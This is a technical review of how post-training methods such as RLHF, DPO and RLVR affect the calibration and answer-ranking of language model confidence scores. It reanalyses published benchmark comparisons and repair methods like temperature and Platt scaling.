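The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which used part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For every question, the researchers recorded the probability of each of the letters A to D, sorted these probabilities into bins, and checked how often the options in each bin were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

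GPT-4 answered about as accurately after RLHF as before. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of human exams, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives an average score of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. Scores on individual exams changed more, for example rising from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad and falling from 90.9% to 84.1% on the SAT writing section.

An average error of 7 percentage points may sound tolerable, but the way OpenAI scored confidence keeps the number low. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 1 and the other three 0, and is right on a share $a$ of the questions. A quarter of the recorded probabilities are then 1, and a share $1-a$ of those options are wrong. The other three quarters are 0, but $(1-a)/3$ of those options are right. The ECE is therefore

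$$\frac{1}{4}(1-a) + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1-a}{3} = \frac{1-a}{2}$$

GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU correctly, so if it were completely confident in every answer, its ECE would be 0.068. The measured ECE of 0.074 is about as high as overconfidence can push it for a model this accurate, although the comparison is rough because the plot covers only part of MMLU. If OpenAI had scored only the chosen option instead of all four, complete confidence would have given an ECE of $1-a$, or 0.136.

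The plot doesn't show which stage of post-training reduced calibration. OpenAI attributes the loss to post-training as a whole and discloses little about that process beyond its use of RLHF.

### Six pairs of open models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made the same kind of comparison with six open models on MMLU. They tested each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt that the base model received and once with the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

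| Model | Accuracy: base, then tuned with template | ECE: base | ECE: tuned, plain prompt | ECE: tuned, with template | Error rate: tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8%, 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0%, 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7%, 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4%, 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
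| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5%, 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0%, 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

In all six pairs, the post-trained model was more accurate and worse calibrated. With the template, the average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.220. Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest increase, from 0.057 to 0.109, and Gemma 3 4B had the largest, from 0.062 to 0.421.

A model that is completely confident in every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, so the error rate in the last column is a ceiling on ECE. After post-training, ECE was just over half of this ceiling for the two Llama models, more than 80% for the two Qwen3 models, and practically all of it for the two Gemma 3 models. A threshold on the raw probabilities of either Gemma model would therefore filter out few wrong answers unless the operator set it extremely close to 1. The results differ much more between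 families than between sizes within a family, so the developer's training recipe probably matters more than the number of parameters.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options, as OpenAI did. But on that measure, a completely confident model with Gemma 3 4B's accuracy would have an ECE of 0.21, half the value in the table. The table's figures therefore probably cover only the chosen option, and GPT-4's 0.074 is not directly comparable with them.

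The set of questions also seems to have been small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies the paper lists correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 285 (e.g. 62.81% is 179 out of 285), which would be five questions from each subject. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance, so this test cannot distinguish most of the base models from perfectly calibrated ones. The increase for Llama 3.1 70B is weak evidence of damage by itself, but the increases for Qwen3 4B and both Gemma models are far too large to be due to chance.

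### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in the meaning of open-ended answers, whereas multiple-choice tests measure only the probability of a letter. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with up to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two mathematics sets, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two factual sets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each model saw five examples in the prompt and then answered every question 50 times. It answered in a few words, in a full sentence, or after a chain of thought. The researchers grouped the 50 answers by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

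Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The loss of calibration in the MMLU pairs therefore also appears when models answer in their own words and the researchers count the answers, so it is not only an effect of how chat models assign probabilities to the letters A to D.

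After chain-of-thought reasoning, the post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K, as the base models were, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. A plausible explanation is that reasoning spreads the samples over more final answers, while reward training concentrates them again. The resulting confidence is still too low for easy problems but too high for hard ones.

An operator who measures a reasoning model's calibration on easy problems could therefore conclude that the model is underconfident, and then raise its confidence on hard problems where it is already too high.

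### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the chat template

To separate the effects of each stage, Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with two models derived from it, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They asked for answers in full sentences. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and fine-tuned models were better calibrated. The theory of proper losses predicts this pattern, since only DPO departs from cross-entropy. But the comparison covers a single lineage, and different fine-tuning data might have given a different result.

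Olmo2, a fully open family of models, allows a similar comparison because its developers released checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. Tan and colleagues tested these checkpoints on TriviaQA and found that all the post-training methods impaired calibration, which suggests that the damage begins with supervised fine-tuning.

The difference between the two results may come partly from how each team measured confidence. Tan and colleagues average the token probabilities within one answer, which makes their measure depend on style. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5. If it answers with that word alone, its measured confidence is 0.5. If it writes "The capital of France is Paris" and gives each of the first five words a probability of 0.98, the average is 0.9, although the probability of "Paris" is still 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning often trains a model to answer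 in predictable full sentences, so it can raise this average without changing the model's answers. The sampling method used for the Mistral models avoids this problem because it counts only how often each meaning comes up.

Style alone probably can't explain the size of the calibration errors that Tan and colleagues found in finished chat models. For Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo2 7B, the ECE of the average token probability was 0.17 to 0.34 on TriviaQA and 0.44 to 0.56 on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine questions. On MMLU, the same models had errors of 0.11 to 0.26.

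The chat template may also worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that, averaged over six models, post-training raised the ECE by 0.131 with the plain prompt and the template added another 0.027. They conclude that training is the main cause and that the template makes the problem worse. This holds for the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models but not for Llama. In Llama 3.1 8B, training added 0.051 and the template 0.049, and in the 70B model the template added slightly more than training did. The chat version of the prompt also worded the instruction differently, so the increase attributed to the template includes any effect of the new wording. Operators should fit thresholds using the exact format in which the model will run.

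### When RLHF did little harm

Two papers from 2023 seem to contradict the view that preference tuning causes most of the calibration loss. Both teams started from Meta's base model LLaMA-7B and ran the post-training stages themselves, so they knew exactly what had changed from each model to the next.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute the loss of calibration to supervised fine-tuning. They trained copies of the model on equal-sized samples from two collections of instructions and answers. The first, Alpaca, has 52,000 examples that a GPT model generated from 175 human-written tasks. The second, OpenAssistant, has conversations written by volunteers. The team then measured calibration on ordinary text, on the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU.

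Fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, more so with Alpaca than with OpenAssistant, and the damage grew with each of the three passes over the data. On MMLU, one pass over OpenAssistant made the model better calibrated than LLaMA, but further passes reversed the gain. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its data is less varied. When they mapped the answers by meaning, Alpaca's fell into tight clusters, while OpenAssistant's spread out more evenly.

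These results do not conflict with the theory, which gives less assurance of calibration for repeated passes over a small set of examples than for pretraining. Zhu and colleagues also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. Fine-tuning with LoRA harmed calibration less, and extra passes often changed the ECE by only about 0.001.

Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model they had fine-tuned on Alpaca. Its ECE did not change significantly, even after three passes. They conclude that RLHF may do no further harm to the calibration of a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

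Their experiment was a mild test, however. They used LoRA for the reinforcement learning as well, and their results show that LoRA limits changes in calibration. They also started from the worst calibrated of their fine-tuned models, so its calibration had less room to get worse. The preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people, and GPT-4 ranked its own answers along with those of two other language models. The experiment shows that a light round of reinforcement learning can leave calibration roughly unchanged, but it gives little reason to expect the same from the heavier training of a commercial chat model.

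Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, found a case in which RLHF improved calibration. They grouped MMLU answers into ten confidence bins, compared the share of right answers in each bin with the ideal value, and averaged the squared differences. RLHF lowered this error from 0.0212 to 0.0162 when applied directly to LLaMA, but raised it from 0.0081 to 0.0102 when applied to a version they had first fine-tuned on about 12,000 instructions.

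Calibration improved in the run that started from plain LLaMA, but Mukobi and colleagues report that RLHF did not significantly raise the reward in that run. RLHF from the fine-tuned model raised the reward substantially, and calibration got worse. The method was also fragile, since 37% of the RLHF runs in their tuning diverged and only 15% increased the reward at all.

The changes were also small. The square root of each error gives the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, which fell from 14.6 to 12.7 percentage points in the run from LLaMA and rose from 9.0 to 10.1 in the other. Unlike ECE, this measure weights every bin equally, so a few answers in a nearly empty bin can move the result as much as thousands in a full one. This makes shifts of one or two points hard to interpret.

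The effect of post-training on calibration also depends on the starting model. LLaMA-7B had a typical gap of 14.6 points before any post-training, so it lacked the good calibration that the theory attributes to base models. Fine-tuning on instructions cut the gap to 9.0 points, much as the first pass over OpenAssistant helped in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. An early base model may handle the multiple-choice format badly, in which case almost any training that teaches the format can improve its calibration. Recent base models do well on MMLU from the start, so they have less to gain from learning the format.

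The paper's own method, SuperHF, had the best results. It samples a batch of, say, 16 answers, keeps the ones that the reward model scores highest, and trains on them with the ordinary supervised loss. Starting from the fine-tuned model, it lowered the error from 0.0081 to 0.0050. Mukobi and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy loss is responsible. SuperHF's penalty may also have helped. The usual RLHF penalty mainly punishes a model for giving answers that the starting model would rarely give, while SuperHF's punishes it for no longer giving answers that the starting model would have given, so it directly counters the loss of alternatives. If that is right, training on the same human preferences could remove more or less calibration depending on the algorithm.

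### Before and after RLVR

Two papers from 2026 isolate how an automatic check affects token probabilities, unlike the comparisons discussed so far. Both use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to choose among fixed options. They used 500 training examples for each task and left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Two of the tests consist of common-sense questions, and the other two ask whether a prompt is "Safe" or "Unsafe", as a guard model would. The confidence is the probability of the token that states the decision. These are the results for the smallest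 model, in percent:

| Test | Start: accuracy, ECE | After RLVR: accuracy, ECE | After supervised fine-tuning: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 67.5, 29.9 | 73.7, 24.4 | 68.6, 7.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.8, 19.0 | 86.2, 11.5 | 79.2, 4.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 82.2, 16.2 | 87.8, 12.2 | 83.7, 3.5 |
| XSTest | 74.9, 23.0 | 79.8, 20.2 | 76.0, 11.9 |

RLVR lowered the ECE in every row because accuracy rose while confidence stayed near 100%, as Yaldiz and colleagues point out. The two moderation tests show this most clearly. After RLVR, the ECE and the error rate on OpenAI Moderation were both 12.2, as expected if nearly every verdict has a probability of almost exactly 1. On both tests and for all three model sizes, the ECE after RLVR was within about half a point of the error rate. Such probabilities give an operator who wants to set a stricter or looser threshold almost no information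 beyond the verdict itself.

The models that Yaldiz and colleagues call "base" were probably the ordinary Qwen3 releases, which had already gone through post-training. Qwen3 4B had an ECE of 21 percentage points on CommonsenseQA before the experiment's RLVR training, whereas the pretrained-only version had about 4 points on MMLU in the six-pair comparison. If the starting models were already post-trained, the experiment shows that RLVR fails to correct existing overconfidence, not that it causes it.

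The last column of the table needs a similar qualification. The supervised models learned to give the correct label immediately, whereas the models trained with RLVR wrote out their reasoning first, so the two columns differ in the use of reasoning as well as in the training method. The supervised training was also ordinary classifier training, because it used labeled examples of the task that the team then tested. Fine-tuning on example conversations, the usual first stage of training a chat model, does not teach a model as directly how often each label is right.

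Reasoning may be the main obstacle to calibration. Yaldiz and colleagues tested whether RLVR could have favored better-calibrated answers by sampling 64 answers to each training question from the starting models and recording the probability of the final decision token. They found no calibrated answers for the training to reinforce. The final token only repeats a decision the model has already reached in its reasoning. Any uncertainty lies in whether another sample would have reasoned its way to a different decision.

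Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B using GRPO, with its thinking mode switched off, and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with eight samples per problem. During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Calibration error, by a measure they call PCE, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though the model became more accurate. Different starting points reconcile this result with that of Yaldiz and colleagues. In the Yaldiz experiment, confidence was already about 97% or higher and had almost no room to rise, so the gain in accuracy determined the change in ECE. In the Ma experiment, confidence started lower and rose faster than accuracy.

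The drop in variance could cause problems even for tools that only rank answers. If all confidences lie between 0.97 and 0.99, the order may still be informative, but it depends on small numerical differences. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the AIME set has only 30 problems.

### Ranking within a matched pair

Most before-and-after comparisons report only calibration. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare ranking, though they call it "calibration". They asked the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B a thousand questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, sampled 12 answers per question, and used how much the answers varied in meaning to predict errors. The AUROC fell from 87.5% for the base model to 79.2% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and from 77.8% to 68.1% on Natural Questions.

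Rescaling the scores would not recover this loss, because it leaves their order unchanged. Cox and colleagues recovered some of it by drawing the 12 answers from six paraphrases of the question, two from each. This raised the chat model's AUROC to 83.6% and 73.1% but hardly changed the base model's. The chat model seems too sure of its answer to any one wording, while its answers to different wordings still reveal some of its uncertainty.

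The two models in any matched pair get different questions wrong, so their AUROCs may differ because the chat model's errors are harder to detect. The team also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which reduces variation in both models' answers and may leave almost none in a model with sharper probabilities.

### From small open models to the frontier

Before-and-after comparisons require access to the base model, which developers of frontier models rarely release. The largest models in these comparisons have about 70 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4, whose size OpenAI did not disclose. Whether the results carry over to the strongest current models depends partly on whether size affects calibration, and the evidence is mixed. Zhu and colleagues tested eight Pythia base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were better calibrated. On MMLU, however,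 all eight scored barely above chance, so the smaller ones were mainly overconfident in guesses. Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration on open questions. For overconfident post-trained models, they found little relation beyond the limit that the error rate places on calibration error.

A low ECE from a very capable model is easy to misread because high accuracy limits how much overconfidence can add to it. A model that answers 97% of a benchmark correctly cannot have an ECE much above 0.03 from overconfidence, even if it is completely sure of every answer. If it were equally sure on a benchmark where it fails half the time, its ECE would be 0.5. To show that a strong model is calibrated, developers would have to test it on questions it often gets wrong.

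*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) measured the calibration of multimodal models, which process images as well as text, on nine test sets before and after fine-tuning and found no consistent change. This is weak evidence about preference tuning because the comparison covers fine-tuning in general, but it does count against the idea that any training after pretraining damages calibration.

Developers could settle how far the results from small models apply, since they have the base models and the checkpoints between stages, but they seem to have stopped publishing such measurements. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the technical reports and model cards of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and OLMo 3. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports calibration.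 The paper presents this review as an illustration and acknowledges that it may have missed isolated cases. The review does not cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the missing calibration scores require only a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each question, and that most of the benchmarks in those reports already provide both. For a model that reasons before it answers, the developer would also have to choose whether to report confidence as the probability of the final token, which may be close to 1 for every answer, or as the share of repeated attempts that reach the same result.

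## Tests across chat models: whether probabilities still separate right from wrong answers

Plaut and colleagues tested whether the probabilities of 14 chat models from several developers still rank right answers above wrong ones. They compared only finished models, so the results can show which models still have a usable signal, but not how much of that signal post-training removed.

### Ranking improves with accuracy, but calibration does not

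The questions came from five multiple-choice datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues), MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande (working out whom a sentence refers to). Plaut and colleagues used up to 6,000 questions from each dataset and asked every model each question in two phrasings, both requesting a letter without an explanation. This produced about 600,000 responses.

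Most of the 14 models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample (p = 0.47). But the more accurate models' probabilities tended to separate right from wrong answers better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. Average AUROC ranged from 51.8% for Falcon 7B, hardly better than guessing, to 85.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. For the ten most accurate models, the probabilities were better than chance at separating the two in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and phrasing, compared with only 20 of 40 for the other four. The two phrasings gave similar results, though larger changes to the prompt can affect the ranking.

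Part of AUROC's correlation with accuracy is probably arithmetic. Suppose a model either has learned the answer to a question or picks an option at random, and its probabilities perfectly distinguish the two cases. They still can't separate its correct guesses from its wrong ones. On four-option questions, the highest possible AUROC is therefore 75% for a model that gets 40% of the questions right and 96% for one that gets 80% right. A weak model can have a low AUROC even if its probabilities perfectly separate learned answers from guesses.

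The same reasoning may explain why WinoGrande had by far the lowest average AUROC, at 57.9% against 66.6% to 71.9% for the other datasets. Its questions have only two options, so a guess is right half the time. At 60% accuracy, the know-or-guess model could reach an AUROC of 89% with four options but only 67% with two. Plaut and colleagues suspect that WinoGrande's deliberately tricky sentences are responsible.

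Accuracy doesn't fully explain how well a model's probabilities separate right from wrong answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR 10.7B both answered about 67% of the questions correctly, but their AUROCs were 75.7% and 59.9%. An operator therefore has to measure this separation for each model and can't infer it from a benchmark score.

### Abstaining with a threshold from 20 questions

To test how useful the ranking is in practice, Plaut and colleagues let the models abstain below the threshold fitted on 20 labeled questions. The table gives the scores per 100 questions, with 1 point for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one.

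| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Score without abstaining | Score with abstaining | Share of questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | −112.9 | −2.7 | 95.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 63.5% | −29.4 | −1.5 | 49.6% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% | 1.5 | 9.4 | 27.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% | 1.7 | 27.0 | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |
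| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | 60.0 | 65.2 | 9.6% |

SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo have almost the same score before abstaining, but abstaining raises GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 25 points and SOLAR's by only 8. The large gains of the weakest models mean little, because any model with a negative score can reach zero by never answering. Falcon 7B almost never answered. With the threshold set using half of all the questions, Mistral 7B scored 0.0, the same as a model that always abstains.

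Setting the threshold with 20 questions worked almost as well as using half the dataset. Using ten was much less reliable, and GPT-4 Turbo's score did not improve. Even with 20, the threshold sometimes lowered a model's score on an individual dataset. For example, when a wrong answer lost 1 point, Yi 34B's score on HellaSwag fell from 51.0 to 46.6.

Fitting a threshold for a stronger model takes more labeled questions, because the sample must include some wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo answered 95.7% of ARC-Challenge correctly. At that accuracy, a model has a 42% chance of answering 20 random questions without an error, and the threshold fitted on that dataset never made GPT-4 Turbo abstain. At 99% accuracy, the chance is 82%. So for current models, an operator should collect questions until the sample contains enough errors, rather than stopping at a fixed size.

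### Newer models

Plaut and colleagues published their results in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and the latest version of their paper covers 15 models and reaches the same conclusions. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) also supports treating calibration and ranking as separate properties, since ECE and AUROC had a correlation of only −0.15 across its models. But it found that more accurate models had higher calibration error, with an average correlation of 0.76, while Plaut and colleagues found no relation. Neither result is a reason to expect better models to be better calibrated.

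*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (October 2026) found a similar split in one model, Microsoft-Decision-1, on specialty examination questions and case descriptions. The model had an ECE of 0.331, so a threshold on its raw probabilities would be badly off, but those probabilities still separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.811.

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, though the Mistral models did not. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and argue that a polarized model has lost any signal that could separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so recalibration cannot help.

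The calibration plots from Müller and colleagues do not show that the probabilities have stopped separating right from wrong answers. If every right answer scored 0.9999 and every wrong one 0.999, they would all fall in the plot's top bin, but the scores would still separate them perfectly. With two options, a temperature of 5 would turn these scores into 0.86 and 0.80. The signal is lost only if the scores no longer differ between right and wrong answers, or if an API rounds the difference away. AUROC would show whether this has happened, but Müller and colleagues report it only as supplementary data and do not use it to judge the models. Their advice that operators check for this separation before relying on the scores still holds.

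### Repairing an RLHF model with one temperature

If right answers still tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, labeled examples can often restore calibration. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried this at Anthropic with a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor at first, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. With two options, this lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.90 to 0.71.

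The same temperature worked for all three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had sharpened this model's probabilities fairly evenly. Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a single temperature cannot fix. According to the theory, this could happen because unequal reward gaps shift the log-odds of different questions by different amounts.

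Temperature scaling cannot repair a bad ranking when there are two options. If the chosen option leads the other by $\Delta$ logits, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

which rises with $\Delta$ at every positive temperature, so AUROC stays exactly the same.

With four options, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by the probability of the chosen option. Suppose the logits are 1, 0, −10 and −10 on one question and 2.2, 0, 0 and 0 on another. The chosen options have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.75. At a temperature of 2.5, these become 0.59 and 0.45. The second falls further because that question has three plausible alternatives, all of which gain probability at the higher temperature. Such changes may improve or worsen the ranking, since the fitting procedure is not designed to improve it.

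### Calibrated scores that say little

One temperature is often too blunt for free-form answers, for which the operator has a single confidence score per answer instead of a logit for every option. Temperature scaling can move this score towards 0.5 but never past it. If a model gives its answers a confidence of 0.8 and only 30% of them are right, no temperature will bring the score down to 0.3. Platt scaling adds a second fitted number that shifts all the scores up or down:

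$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the original score, often expressed as log-odds, and $a$ and $b$ come from labeled examples. Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores as long as $a$ is positive. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any rising step function, but it can create ties.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compared these methods. For Gemma 2 9B, the confidence computed from token probabilities had an ECE of 0.105. Temperature scaling raised it slightly, to 0.113, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.014. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.109, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.012. Temperature scaling can work much better on other tasks. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a fitted temperature of 2.37 removed about 85% of Llama 3.1 8B's calibration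 error on a hard set of arithmetic word problems, leaving an ECE of 0.091.

A score can have a low ECE after such a repair and still be nearly worthless. In the social science test, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.076 to 0.012, but the Brier score was still 0.249. For a calibrated score $p$, the expected Brier score is the average of $p(1-p)$, so a value of 0.249 means that the scores typically lie within about three percentage points of 50%. The repaired scores match the model's overall accuracy of about 50% but give almost no information about which answers are right.

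In a similar case, *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured the entropy of the model's token probabilities on 790 questions, and Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.182 to 0.021. The paper describes RLHF as preserving the order of the scores while destroying calibration. But the AUROC was 0.599, so the scores separated right from wrong answers only weakly, and the Brier score was still 0.247 after scaling. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) found a better ranking when it tested small models on science questions. Without examples in the prompt, Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.204 to 0.068 and left AUROC at 0.713.

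### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues use labels to retrain the model itself. They attribute its overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model exaggerates the preferences of its raters. If 70% of raters prefer one answer to another, for example, a collapsed model might give that answer 95% of the pair's combined probability. They argue that this exaggeration extends to pairs the model has never seen, and in turn to the letters A to D, so that the model strongly favors one letter whether or not it is correct. Their experiments measure the overconfidence but do not isolate preference collapse as the cause. Other explanations, such as a reward that sharpens all of a model's probabilities, would predict much the same overconfidence.

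The remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the finished chat model to predict the letter of the right answer. As in pretraining, the loss is cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong answers heavily. Xiao and colleagues chose four poorly calibrated models and trained them on 3,000 questions from MMLU, the medical dataset MedMCQA and the science dataset OpenBookQA. They then tested the models on new questions from the same three datasets and on ARC-Challenge, which was not used in training. The table gives the ECE.

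| Model | Same datasets: untreated, temperature, CFT | ARC-Challenge: untreated, temperature, CFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195, 0.113, 0.024 | 0.121, 0.068, 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142, 0.060, 0.038 | 0.085, 0.022, 0.033 |
| Olmo2 7B | 0.156, 0.067, 0.054 | 0.133, 0.116, 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.080, 0.065 | 0.132, 0.099, 0.042 |

CFT had the lowest error for all four models on the familiar datasets, and accuracy rose slightly. The models also kept most of the benefits of preference tuning. GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of the same models without CFT between 46% and 62% of the time.

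On ARC-Challenge, the temperature fitted on the other datasets did about as well as CFT for Llama and better for Vicuna, but it removed only 12% of the error for Olmo2 and 25% for Mistral. An operator can't tell in advance which result to expect on a new task. Fitted corrections are safer when the task stays the same. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that confidence calibrated on one part of a dataset stayed calibrated on the rest.

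A correction can even make confidence estimates worse on a new task. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted a map from token probabilities to calibrated confidence, using agreement between sampled answers in place of labels. When the researchers applied a map fitted on one mathematics dataset to another, it did worse than the raw probabilities. Labels might have produced a better map, but the same probability could still correspond to different rates of correct answers on different tasks.

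Xiao and colleagues also ask when a model can regain its calibration without losing accuracy. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy a model can reach while perfectly calibrated. A model below this threshold is "calibratable", meaning training can in principle remove all its calibration error without lowering its accuracy. A model above the threshold must retain some calibration error. They place ordinary preference-tuned models below it because CFT improved these models' calibration without reducing their accuracy.

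To push models above the threshold, the team also trained them to predict the text of the questions and added a penalty for miscalibration. For the Llama model, accuracy on the familiar datasets rose from 62% to 83%, but ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 under CFT. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, so most of the gain was specific to the training datasets.

The threshold is hard to use because, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how to calculate it for a given network. It also doesn't limit repairs made outside the network. An operator could replace every confidence with the model's accuracy measured on labeled answers. This would bring the ECE to zero at any accuracy, but confidence would no longer rank the answers. The trade-off therefore applies only to how further training changes the model's own probabilities.

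### Free-form answers

Xiao and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller included open questions when they tested seven instruction-tuned models, among them Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5 27B and a small Gemma 4 model, in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026). On AmbigQA, whose questions often have several readings, they used the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities as its confidence. Llama 3.3 70B had a calibration error of 0.543, measured with a version of ECE that does not depend on bins. Only 42.6% of its answers matched a reference answer exactly, so complete confidence in every answer would give an error of about 0.574. Exact matching marks some correct answers as wrong because of their wording, which makes the model look more overconfident than it is.

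Fine-tuning on 5,000 labeled questions lowered the calibration error to 0.127. DART, the method Nikas and colleagues propose, lowered it to 0.090 by discouraging changes to the model's activations except along directions that distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear ones. When it used random directions instead, the error was 0.136. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on right answers, as with CFT, and the ambiguity directions added a smaller gain. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression also greatly reduced calibration error in the untreated models, without retraining.

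*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adapted CFT to free-form answers and tested whether its effect carried over from one set of factual questions, PopQA, to another, TriviaQA. The paper's own method, CALM, did better than CFT. Its average error, measured with a semantic version of ECE, was 0.067, compared with 0.085 for the untreated models. Because the untreated models' error was already low, even a successful method makes a modest difference.

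### Long answers, reasoning and agents

Multiple-choice tests reduce the answer to one token. The long scientific answers that Müller and colleagues studied averaged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert science questions. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a total probability of about 0.00004. Müller and colleagues tested a method designed to count only changes of meaning. It groups the likely alternatives to each token by whether they contradict the text, then multiplies the resulting confidences. The scores still fell almost to zero for both right and wrong answers.

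Averaging would prevent the collapse, but more probable text is not always more accurate. *When are likely answers right?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compared ways of generating answers. Methods that search for the most probable text, such as beam search, often found sequences that were more probable than ordinary samples but correct less often. Methods that sample more often from high-probability sequences, without searching for the most probable one, tended to improve both probability and accuracy. So an operator who always picks the most probable of several long answers may get more errors.

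The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. Müller and colleagues found that the final letter's probability collapsed in gpt-oss and Magistral, which tended to commit to one option early. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which weighed several options in their reasoning, calibration was about as good as in the base models or better. But Yaldiz and colleagues found that Qwen3 models gave their final decision a probability close to 1. The two teams used different tasks and prompts, so the effect may depend on these as well as on the model. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the differences between providers, but they could not test this without access to those methods.

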